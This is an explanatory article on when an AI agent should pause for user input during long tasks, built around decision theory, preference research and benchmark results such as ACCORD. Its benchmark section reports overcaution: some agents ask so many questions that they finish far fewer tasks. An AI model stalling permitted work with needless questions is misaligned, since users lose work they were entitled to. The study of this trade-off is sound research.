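# Pausing or pressing ahead when a user's goals depend on intermediate results

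## The choice between pausing and pressing ahead

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks for a user by searching, running code, writing documents and operating other software. During a long task, the agent often learns something that could change what the user wants next. It can stop and let the user decide, or guess and carry on. Researchers study this choice under several names, including clarification, confirmation and assistance.

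A user who owns a web shop might ask an agent to find out why online sales fell in March and to prepare the response. The agent goes through the order records, compares prices and looks at rival shops. The same request can call for different work depending on the cause it finds. If a pricing error made one product line far too expensive, the user probably wants the price corrected, and perhaps a refund for the customers who overpaid. If a new competitor has opened with lower prices, the user has a business decision to make, and "the response" could mean discounts, an advertising campaign or smaller stock orders. If the data is wrong, say because one payment provider's orders stopped reaching the database, then sales never fell and the user wants only a repaired report.

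An *intermediate result* causes the fall. It is anything the agent learns or produces before the end of the task that affects how the task should continue. In a *pause*, the agent stops, shows the user the current state of the work and waits for a decision. *Pressing ahead* means continuing on the agent's best guess of what the user wants, without waiting.

Either choice can go wrong. An agent that presses ahead may finish the wrong thing, such as a polished discount plan for an owner who would never sell at a lower margin. An agent that pauses may do so unnecessarily, either because the answer is obvious, such as whether to fix a price with a misplaced decimal point, or because the user would be equally happy with either option. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two risks and names three factors that should guide the choice: how ambiguous the request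 is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort a question requires from the user.

Eight people tried existing agents for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026). Seven disliked checking the work only at the end, and one of them had received a result so far from the original intention that the whole run was a waste of time. Another participant would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

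A wrong guess matters less when the user can easily correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on ambiguous questions, including in a version where the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. In a comparison on a small language model, their agent asked fewer questions in that version and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections. Asking fewer questions is sensible when the agent's output is a paragraph, but less so when it is a sales plan, because correcting a finished plan means throwing away hours of work.

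The choice matters more in longer unattended runs. When an agent works for two minutes, the user sees a wrong guess almost at once. Over several hours, the agent meets more results that could change the goal, and more work builds on each guess before the user looks. Needless pauses also do more harm, because the user is busy elsewhere and the work may sit idle until they return. Runs without human help are becoming more common. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 coding agents completed 35% of research tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band without human intervention, up from 13% in March. Those hours measure how long a person would need, so the agent's own run may be shorter.

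### What counts as a pause

Most messages between an agent and a user are not pauses in the sense above. A progress report ("the fall is confined to one product line; checking prices next") needs no reply, and the agent keeps working whether or not the user reads it. A pause includes a report of this kind, but the agent stops working until the user replies.

A request for permission stops the work, but the agent already has a single course of action and needs the user to allow it. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *AppWorld-UL*, a test of agents that use everyday apps, with a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds several shirts in the order history and has to ask which one. Then the larger size turns out to be out of stock, so the user must choose an alternative. The agent is asking permission only when the price has risen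 and it wants a go-ahead for the purchase. Chen and colleagues point out that the distinction is not strict, because a user who hears that the price has risen may ask for a different product. An agent that can process only a yes or a no will miss that request.

Zhou and colleagues study a related kind of stop, in which a user who knows what they want checks the work so far for mistakes, such as a wrong click by the agent. In the sales task, asking the owner to verify that the agent read the right month's records would be a check, whereas asking whether to match the competitor's prices would be a pause for a decision.

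Questions asked before work starts are less disruptive, because nothing has to stop. *IntentRL* (2026) describes an agent that asks the user a series of questions, after which a second program turns the conversation into a detailed brief for a research agent. This works for things the user already knows, such as which markets to cover, but works badly for things like a competitor nobody has heard of yet. People who delegate long work seem to sense this problem. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people write instructions for such work, participants said they often lacked a clear picture of what they wanted, and they wrote extensive conditions for when the AI should check in. With a condition like "come back to me if the cause is outside the company", the user chooses in advance when the AI should pause and waits until then to decide what it should do next.

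An interruption comes from the user. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) sort interruptions into additions to the request, corrections of it and withdrawals of part of it. By default, they send the message when the agent is 60% of the way through a web task. By design, the first request and the later messages always add up to one original task. So their simulated user (a program, usually a language model, that plays the user in training or testing) states a settled goal late rather than forming a new one in response to what the agent found.

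Interruptions are also a poor substitute for pauses, because they depend on the user noticing something. Six of the eight participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said that even though they could take over from the agent, they were unsure when to look. If the agent discovers a competitor that the owner of the web shop doesn't know about, the owner has no reason to interrupt.

Real logs contain a mix of these kinds of contact. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, and much less often to request approval. Some of those choices were presumably pauses of the kind discussed here, and others were plain technical questions.

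### Utility, belief and expected utility

Comparing a pause with pressing ahead takes a way to score outcomes and a way to handle doubt. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is by the user's own lights. The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the different things the user may want. *Expected utility* combines them: it is the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If g stands for a possible goal, b(g) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(g, a) for the utility of action a when g is the true goal, then

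EU(a) = Σ b(g) · U(g, a), added up over all the possible goals.

The best action is not always the one that fits the user's most likely goal. Suppose the agent has found the new competitor and, to use invented numbers, assigns probability 0.6 to the owner wanting discounts and 0.4 to the owner wanting to hold prices and advertise. A finished plan has utility 10 if it is the kind the owner wants and 0 otherwise. Writing the discount plan then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and writing the advertising plan has 4. A shorter paper that sketches both plans might have utility 7 whichever goal is the true one, which would make it the best of the three options.

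Pausing is an alternative to all these options. Its benefit is the *value of information*, which is how much the expected utility of the best choice rises if the agent learns something before choosing. Its drawback is the *pause cost*, which is the user's time and attention, plus the delay.

### The sales task as a decision process

So far we have considered a single choice, but a long task involves a series of them. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step, the task is in some state, and the agent takes an action that leads to a new state with a certain probability and brings a reward, which is a gain or loss of utility. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* is a rule that picks the action for each state, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. It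 may therefore involve a small loss now, such as bothering the owner, for a larger gain later.

An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), some of the state is hidden. The agent forms a belief about the hidden part from its observations, and its policy picks actions based on that belief. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), which deals with robots that share control with a person, uses the special case in which the person's goal is the only unknown. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) credits Fern and colleagues with such a model of assistance in 2007.

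From the moment the agent has found the competitor, the sales task fits this form:

| Part of the POMDP | In the sales task |
|---|---|
| Visible state | The records, prices and drafts, the finding about the competitor, and the conversation so far |
| Hidden state | The owner's goal: discounts, or held prices with advertising |
| Actions | Search, calculate, write part of a plan, ask the owner, deliver the finished plan |
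| Transitions | A search adds data, writing adds text, a question adds the owner's reply |
| Observations | Search results and whatever the owner says |
| Reward | The utility of the delivered plan given the owner's goal, minus the cost of every question |

Asking the user is one of the agent's possible actions, so the same policy has to decide between writing another page and sending a message. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of agents in online shopping and travel booking, is set up this way, with one set of actions for the software and one for messages to the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues derive the same structure from a cooperative game in which user and agent share the user's reward but only the user knows the goal. They then fix a model of the user's behavior, which gives the probability of each possible reply under each possible goal, and this turns the game into a POMDP. The solution can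 only be as good as the model of the user, which in their experiments is a language model.

The agent uses the same probabilities to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After every message from the user, it multiplies its old belief in each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have sent the message, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent finds an old email in which the owner tells a colleague to protect the margin. If an owner who favours discounts would write this with probability 0.2, and one who favours held prices with probability 0.6, the weights become 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for discounts and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for held prices. After rescaling, the beliefs are one third and two thirds, so held prices are now the better guess, and the agent did not have to pause to ask. An agent that never looks for such evidence will pause to ask for answers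 it could have found in the files.

### When the result changes the goal

In the model above, the owner has one fixed goal that the agent does not know. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues draw the user's intent once, at the start, and *IntentRL* also holds it constant throughout the dialogue. A fixed goal suits an owner who has firm views on price wars but has not mentioned them. It can also cover wishes that depend on the result, if the hidden goal is a list of conditional instructions, such as correcting the price if it was an error and advertising if the cause was a competitor. The list stays the same, and the agent could ask about any item in advance. A fixed goal does not suit an owner who has no instruction for a competitor and forms a view only on learning that one exists.

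What the model then needs is a rule for how the goal itself moves. *NOPA* (2023), on helpers in the home, includes one in its formal model:

p(g′ | s, g, a, s′)

Here p(g′ | s, g, a, s′) is the probability that the goal becomes g′, given the old state of the world s, the old goal g, the agent's action a and the new state s′, which includes the intermediate result. The agent now updates its belief in two stages. It first computes the probability of each new goal g′ by summing p(g′ | s, g, a, s′) · b(g) over all the old goals, and then applies Bayes' rule to what the user says.

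The extra term changes what an early question can achieve. Suppose the owner at first wants only to win back the lost sales, but after hearing of a competitor would want discounts with probability 0.6 and would want to hold prices with probability 0.4. If the agent asks about the owner's goal on the first morning and gets an honest, complete answer, its forecast for the case of a competitor is still 0.6 to 0.4. No truthful answer that morning could make that forecast more certain.

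*NOPA* assumes that the helper and the user both see the whole state of the world, but in the sales task the agent learns about the competitor before the owner does. The state therefore also has to record what the user has seen, and showing the user a result becomes an action that can change the goal. *ACCORD* gives the example of a shopper who does not know that running shoes can have carbon-fibre plates, and wants them once the agent mentions a shoe that does. It calls this a *triggered preference*. If the agent presses ahead without reporting the result, the preference forms only when the finished work arrives, when acting on it takes the most rework.

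*ACCORD* simplifies its tests by giving the simulated user a complete list of preferences from the start, with an instruction to reveal certain ones only after the agent brings up the relevant fact. To the agent, this looks much the same as a user whose goals change during the task. But a list written in advance can't account for cases where the way the agent presents a result affects which preference the user forms.

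Writing the task as a POMDP is much easier than solving it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that exact planning is intractable and that existing solvers cannot handle goals and replies in ordinary language. Their own method looks only one question ahead. In their household cooking test, the agent asks all its questions before it starts cooking, and they leave fully mixing questions with work in progress to future research. The web shop owner's task depends on that mixing, because the question worth asking arises only when the agent is halfway through the job.

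## How a user's goal can depend on an intermediate result

The web shop owner's request leaves several kinds of gaps. The owner could fill some in a minute if asked, but nobody could fill others until the agent has found the cause. The kind of gap determines whether the agent should ask on the first morning, follow a rule the owner has set, or stop halfway.

### Five cases in the sales task

An *unstated preference* is something the user already wants but has not said. Suppose the owner has refused for years to sell below a 30% margin but didn't mention it. The agent could learn this before starting work by asking about margins, or from a standing instruction, which the user gives once to cover later situations ("never go below 30%"). It could also pause halfway through to ask, but by then it may have drafted a plan around deep discounts.

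A *contingent preference* depends on how an earlier step turns out. The user can often state it in advance. For instance, the owner may already know that overcharged customers should get refunds. Asking early works if the agent asks about the right branch. If the agent asks "What do you want?", the owner will probably say "more sales", but if it asks "If we overcharged people, should I prepare refunds?", the owner can give an answer it can use. However, covering every branch would take many questions, most of them about causes that the agent later rules out.

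A *triggered preference*, like the shopper's wish for carbon-fibre plates, is a contingent preference that the user forms only on seeing the result. Suppose the agent finds that the new competitor offers free returns for a full year. The owner had never considered returns as a reason for falling sales, and now wants to match the offer. The agent could not have learned this by asking earlier, because the owner had not yet formed the preference. A standing instruction can at most specify when to stop, so the agent has to pause.

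Sometimes the original goal can't be achieved. The owner wanted sales back at their old level by summer without any price cuts, but the agent calculates that no plan within the budget would do that. The owner may accept some price cuts, a later date or a bigger budget. An owner who said at the start that the margin matters more than the date has already settled the question. But people seldom list fallbacks for obstacles they don't expect, so the agent will usually have to report the obstacle and ask.

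Finally, the user may have a *change of mind unrelated to the work*. In *EvoArena* (2026), a test of how agents keep their memory up to date, a user who likes intense hiking avoids it after an injury, then takes up light trail walks after recovering. Similarly, the owner might receive an offer for the whole business halfway through the task and lose interest in next year's advertising. The agent could not have predicted the offer by asking about the sales data. A pause would catch the change only if the agent happened to stop after the offer arrived and the owner mentioned it, so the user needs an easy way to interrupt.

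| Case | Early question | Standing instruction | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated preference | Settles it | Settles it | Settles it, later than necessary |
| Contingent preference the user can state | Settles it if the agent asks about the right branch | Settles it | Settles it |
| Triggered preference | Cannot settle it | Can only say when to stop | Needed |
| Unachievable goal | Settles it if someone foresees the obstacle | Settles it if the user has ranked the fallbacks | Usually needed |
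| Unrelated change of mind | Cannot settle it | Cannot settle it | Catches it only by luck |

### Cases near the borders

Suppose the owner reads about the competitor, has lunch with an accountant and comes back wanting to drop the shop's weakest product line. This could be a triggered preference or an unrelated change of mind. One way to tell is to ask whether the owner would have wanted the same thing if the agent had found a pricing error instead. If so, the finding about the competitor didn't cause the change, and pausing then would have been no better than pausing at any other time.

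A harder case is an instruction that fits the result only in its wording. Suppose the owner said "if it's a competitor, match their prices", and the competitor turns out to be a liquidator who will sell off old stock for six weeks and then leave. The owner was probably picturing a permanent rival. Hearing the details may trigger a new preference that replaces the one the owner seemed to have stated in advance. The agent therefore has a reason to pause even though its instruction covers the case.

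Unstated and triggered preferences can also be hard to tell apart. *ACCORD*, the test of shopping and travel agents, includes a sample scenario in which a traveller refuses to fly with United, Alaska or American Airlines, and labels this a triggered preference. A real traveller with that aversion could name the three airlines if the agent asked which ones to avoid, so the preference is unstated by the definitions above. Some preferences fall in between, because the user already holds them but recalls them only on seeing an example. Showing concrete options can bring out both these and triggered preferences.

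When a user's goal turns out to be unachievable, the user may have had a second choice in mind all along, or may start thinking about one only after hearing that the first is impossible. In the latter case, the fallback is itself a triggered preference, and the obstacle is the result that triggers it.

### Writing conditional wishes down

*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) introduced the *conditional preference network*, a compact notation for preferences that a user can state in advance. The network has a node for each variable the user cares about. An arrow runs from one variable, the parent, to another, the child, if the parent's value affects which value of the child the user prefers. Each node has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. The rankings hold "all else being equal", meaning that they compare only outcomes that differ in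 that one variable.

Their first example is a dinner at which the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with the fish but red with the vegetables. A network for the sales task can have the same form, with one more variable in front:

| Variable | Parent | The owner's ranking (≻ means "is better than") |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the fall | None | Pricing error ≻ competitor |
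| Price | Cause | If a pricing error: cut ≻ hold. If a competitor: hold ≻ cut |
| Email to customers | Price | If cut: about price ≻ about service. If held: about service ≻ about price |

The definition requires a ranking for every variable, including the cause, which the owner does not choose. Here the ranking reflects which cause the owner would rather hear.

A single sweep from parents to children is enough to find the best outcome. Variables with a known value keep it, and every other variable gets its best value given its parents. Once the agent has found the competitor, the best outcome is to hold prices and send an email about service. If the agent had found a pricing error instead, the same tables would have led to a price cut and an email about the lower price. The owner can therefore provide for both findings before the agent starts.

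The tables also rank the other outcomes. With a competitor as the cause, the order is:

hold, service ≻ hold, price ≻ cut, price ≻ cut, service

Each step changes one variable. The first and last steps follow from the email table and the middle one from the price table. The owner prefers the second outcome, which holds prices but has the wrong email for that decision, to the third, which makes the wrong decision to cut prices but has the right email for a cut. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, going against a parent's ranking is worse than going against a child's, although the user never said so.

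The network doesn't always produce such a neat ranking. Suppose the owner prefers held prices to cuts and recovery by summer to recovery by winter, and neither preference depends on the other. The best outcome is held prices with recovery by summer. If that is impossible, the network doesn't determine whether held prices with a winter recovery are better than cuts with a summer recovery. Although the owner answered each question honestly and completely, the agent still doesn't know which fallback the owner prefers. It needed to ask about that trade-off directly.

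*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for tasks in which earlier choices limit later ones. For example, a user booking cinema tickets may pick a theatre and then find that it has no IMAX screen. The assistant keeps a list of the user's preferences, marking each as hard ("must", "only") or soft ("prefer", "ideally"). When the available options conflict with the list, it proposes a step to go back to and records which path failed. In an experiment with 33 people, final bookings left fewer hard preferences unmet than with an ordinary chat assistant, although success rates and completion times did not differ significantly. The assistant also sorted and filtered the options on screen, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from going back.

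Boutilier and colleagues deliberately leave out multi-stage decisions and uncertainty about outcomes. Their rankings also don't show how strong each preference is, so an agent cannot tell from them whether the wrong email would be a minor problem or a disaster. Triggered preferences cause a more basic difficulty. If the owner has no ranking for prices when the competitor is a liquidator, the agent can see the empty row and ask about it. But if the owner has never thought about returns, the network has no variable for them, so the agent sees no gap to ask about.

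### Wanting to keep options open

People often realize that they don't know what they will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between *menus*, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Someone who is sure of their taste values a menu only for its best item, so they value two menus combined exactly as much as the better of the two. Kreps examined people who may strictly prefer the combined menu to either one, and represented them as uncertain about their future tastes.

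Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give a later form of the value of a menu A:

V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max U_s(p), where the sum is over all possible tastes s and the maximum is over the options p in A.

Here μ(s) is the probability the person assigns to having taste s, and U_s(p) is the utility of option p to someone with that taste. The maximum is inside the sum because the person will know their taste by the time they choose.

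Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner expects to favour advertising with probability 0.7, in which case advertising would be worth 8 and discounts 2. With probability 0.3, the owner expects to favour discounts, in which case discounts would be worth 6 and advertising 1. Keeping only advertising available has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, and keeping only discounts available has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. Keeping both available has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, so the owner has good reason to tell the agent not to cancel the advertising slot or delete the discount codes yet.

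Ahn and Sarver explain that choices between menus of options cannot show whether a possible taste matters because it is likely or because it would matter a lot if it arose. An owner who insists on keeping discounts available may expect to want them, or may think that unlikely but fear the loss if they were gone. Sadowski's *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (2009) approaches the problem by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. In the formula of *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013), each observed state i has its own probabilities μ_i(s) over tastes. This is close to the owner's situation, with the cause of the fall as the observed state. Learning the cause changes how likely each taste is, but not how much an option is worth to someone with a given taste.

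If μ_i puts all the probability on a single taste for each cause, the owner can write complete instructions on the first morning. If for one cause, such as a competitor, μ_i spreads the probability over several tastes, the owner can foresee wanting either discounts or advertising and still answer only "I'll decide when I see it". The preferences are contingent in both cases, and the owner has foreseen every possible taste, but asking early can settle the matter only in the first case.

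A wish for a year of free returns is a different case, because the owner never imagined it. Ahn and Sarver give a formal test that separates foreseen from unforeseen tastes by comparing the options people keep on the menu with the ones they later choose. If someone saw no value in keeping an option but later sometimes picks it, and not just to break a tie, they failed to foresee the taste behind that choice. An owner fits this pattern if they would have let the agent rule out free returns without compensation, but choose them after hearing of the competitor.

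The test needs data on how often a person would make each choice. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that this is a problem, because a surprise changes the person, so choices made before and after it can't be treated as coming from the same subject. They also leave aside people who sense that they are overlooking something without knowing what. This group may well include many users who delegate long tasks, such as the participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* who wrote conditions for when the AI should check in.

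*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their later choices. An owner who knows that bad news leads them to cut prices in a panic might tell the agent to hold prices and carry on whatever it finds. If the agent then paused to offer the option of discounts, it would bring back the temptation the owner wanted to avoid.

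### Preferences that form during the choice

In the models above, a person has a definite preference by the time they choose. Slovic reviews evidence against this assumption in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argues that when options are complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar, people often construct a preference as they are asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the result.

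In one of the best-known experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered two bets to players in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 chance to lose 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 chances to lose 5. Both have an average gain of 9 chips. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but when asked to name a selling price for each, they put the higher price on the bet with the larger prize about 88% of the time. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the other one.

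Economists tried to eliminate these reversals. Grether and Plott listed thirteen objections, redesigned the experiment to meet them, and still found the effect. Other researchers later removed it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice can apparently produce stable preferences, but the owner of a web shop faces a new competitor perhaps once in several years. An agent that asks the owner to choose between discounts and advertising may get a different answer than if it asks how much each is worth. If the owner has no settled view, neither answer is a more accurate report of what the owner already wanted.

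Such preferences can fade quickly. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to rate job features such as commute and salary, choose between two job offers, and then rate the features again. By the time of the choice, the ratings had shifted in favour of the offer each student preferred. A week later, the ratings were back to about where they began. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

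The change in how much weight the students gave each feature faded less. Features that counted against the chosen job fell in importance from 5.7 to 4.57 on a scale of 0 to 8, and had recovered only to 4.75 a week later. The jobs were imaginary, and before the last ratings the students read that both employers had moved out of state. An owner who has just signed an advertising contract may stay attached to the reasons for it much longer.

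These experiments bear on what an agent should remember from a pause. Once the owner learns about the competitor's returns policy, they keep that knowledge. But an owner who says "margin is everything" while deciding to hold prices may just be building a case for that decision. If the agent uses the remark to set stock orders a week later, it may give margins more weight than the owner now does.

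### Learning from outcomes the agent cannot see

So far the agent has learned the result first and the owner has heard about it afterwards. But sometimes the user has the better view. Suppose the agent runs a weekly promotion for the shop. The owner sees how customers behave on the phone, how tired the staff are and how unpleasant the bargain hunters can be. The owner learns from this which promotions are worth having, but the agent sees only which ones the owner asks for.

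Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, model this situation. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", each with an unknown average reward. In the assistive version, every round has three steps:

1. The human requests an arm, based on the rewards so far.
2. The robot sees the request and pulls that arm or another one.
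3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what reward it gave. The robot never sees the reward.

The measure of success is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. If the human already knows what they want and only occasionally requests the wrong arm, the robot can easily help by pulling the arm they have requested most often. Its expected regret then stays finite however long the game lasts.

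The same method can fail badly with a human who is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a case with one option of known value and one of unknown value, where the human always asks for whichever has looked better so far. In the shop example, the owner knows what discounts bring in but has never tried a loyalty scheme. If the scheme has a poor first week, the owner asks for discounts, the agent supplies them, and nobody tries the scheme again, even if it would have been much better over time. An agent that treats early requests as settled preferences can lock in a mistake the user made from inexperience.

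A robot that accounts for the human's learning can do better. If the human most often requests the arm with the best results so far, the robot can follow the most frequent request while still trying every arm, but less and less often. The average regret per round then goes to zero.

Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. In 90% of rounds, one simulated human asked for the arm that had done best so far, and otherwise it asked for a random arm. It gained 2.13 more reward with a robot trained for that kind of learner than it did alone, but 3.95 less with a robot trained to assume that the human already knew the best arm. Four of the five simulated learners did worse with a robot trained on that assumption than they did alone.

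In another version, the robot could pull an arm itself or let the human choose. The trained robot first tried the arms evenly so that the human got to know them, then let the human choose and watched, and finally pulled the arm that seemed best. It started by trying the arms evenly only when it allowed for a human who was learning. Similarly, an owner who doesn't yet know what a loyalty scheme is like may need a short trial before it's useful to ask them about it.

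These experiments used simple programs in place of humans. The model also assumes that pulling one arm leaves the others unchanged, which suits weekly promotions better than a sales plan, where each page builds on earlier ones.

### How agents handle the different cases

*ACCORD* tests several of these cases, with 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. It distinguishes four "preference dynamics". Two cover unstated preferences. In *hard underspecification*, the preference is a firm requirement, while in *soft underspecification*, failing to meet it loses only part of the score. The other two are *unachievable* and *triggered* preferences. *ACCORD* has no separate category for conditional preferences that the user could state in advance, or for changes of mind unrelated to the work.

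A language model plays the user under strict rules. It states a hard preference only when the agent asks about it and offers a fallback only after the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable. It deflects general questions and reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the exact feature. The agent has up to 50 steps in the shop or booking system and 20 turns of conversation.

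The test covered five models, all released before 2026, using two prompting methods. With ReAct, the agent writes a short rationale before each action. With UncReAct, it must first declare whether it is unsure about a relevant preference, then message the user if it is or continue with the task if it isn't.

The extra step helped little. On travel tasks, Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it finished 22.5% of them instead of 95.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent about 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5, but its overall score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. Claude was still the strongest model, but no model satisfied every preference in more than 29.1% of shopping tasks with any method.

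The next table gives the average score for each kind of preference, where 1 means fully satisfied. The first number in each cell is for ReAct and the second is for UncReAct. The averages exclude unfinished tasks.

| Model | Hard | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.15 / 0.18 |
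| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| **Travel** | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.46 |
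| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

*ACCORD* concludes that triggered preferences are universally the hardest. In shopping they clearly are, with models scoring 0.09 to 0.30 on them and at least 0.61 on every other kind. The shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences, so if a model's true success rate were 20%, chance would typically move its score by about 0.07. That makes it unsafe to rank the models by their scores on triggered preferences, but it cannot explain the gap between these scores and those for the other kinds.

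The test's design may explain part of the gap. The shop has 1.2 million products, and *ACCORD* built its triggered preferences from unusual product options, such as protein powder in a pack of exactly 19 servings. An agent could describe several sensible products to the user without mentioning that size. The simulated user also makes errors, and in checks on the shopping test it revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the cases where it should have.

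The claim does not hold in travel. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Claude score lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones under both prompting methods, though the difference for GPT-4.1 with ReAct is only 0.002. Llama and GPT-5.1 do worse on triggered preferences, GPT-5.1 by a small margin. The travel scenarios contain about 175 triggered preferences and 228 unachievable ones, so these scores are based on more cases than the shopping result.

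The design of the travel test probably contributes to the reversal. For each unachievable preference, *ACCORD* adds a decoy that satisfies everything except the user's fallback. An agent that never learns the fallback can easily book the decoy, which fails the unachievable preference but satisfies any triggered one. An agent can also satisfy a triggered preference by booking the right flight for other reasons, without uncovering the preference. The travel scores for triggered preferences may therefore overstate how often agents showed users the facts they needed to form a view.

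## What a pause is worth

Suppose the agent has found the new competitor and is considering two responses: (A) a discount plan, or (B) holding prices and paying for advertising. Based on the owner's past decisions, the agent gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. Using invented numbers again, the right response is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and pausing subtracts 1.

If the agent presses ahead, it should choose A, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it pauses and the owner gives a clear answer, it will produce the right response, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9. Pausing is therefore better, provided nobody can undo a wrong response.

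Decision theorists worked out the general calculation in the 1960s, notably Ronald Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under belief b. The agent doesn't know what the owner will reply, but for each possible reply y it can estimate the probability p(y) and the belief b_y that it would hold after hearing it. The value of information is then

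VoI = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b), added up over all the possible replies.

The agent should pause if the value of information exceeds the pause cost. In the example, V(b) is 8 and V(b_y) is 10 after either reply, so the value of information is 2, which exceeds the pause cost of 1. The 2 comes entirely from the 20% of cases in which pausing prevents a mistake that would reduce the value by 10.

A reply that would not change the agent's action has no value, even if it is informative. Suppose the agent asks whether last year's promotion went well. "Yes" has probability 2/3 and would raise its belief in A to 0.9, while "no" would lower it to 0.6. The agent would choose A after either reply, so its expected utility after asking is 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 6 = 8, the same as before. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a reply can also matter because it gives the agent permission for something. If a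 reply would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions, the question cannot be worth asking for information alone.

*Information gain*, by contrast, measures how much a reply reduces the agent's uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty matters for the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information with information gain on ambiguous questions, using a small language model. The agent that used value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. A version that used information gain asked up to 9 questions and stayed just below 0.54. The saving in questions is clearer than the gain in score, which is small, although even an agent that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.62.

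### When the work can be redone

The calculation changes if the owner can send a wrong plan back. Suppose redoing the plan reduces the value by 3, including the owner's time to explain what was wrong. If the owner always notices a wrong plan, pressing ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 9.4, which is more than the 9 from pausing. If the owner notices a wrong plan only half the time, pressing ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 7 = 8.7, and pausing is again the better choice.

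More generally, let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, U the utility of the right response, r the cost of redoing the work and n the probability that the user notices a mistake. With a wrong response worth 0, pausing wins if

pause cost < (1 − p) · [U − n · (U − r)].

The expression in square brackets is the average loss from a wrong guess. The last column of the table shows how sure the agent must be before pressing ahead.

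| Situation | Pressing ahead | Pausing | Press ahead if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the response | 8 | 9 | 90% |
| Redoing is possible, user always notices | 9.4 | 9 | 67% |
| Redoing is possible, user notices half the time | 8.7 | 9 | 85% |

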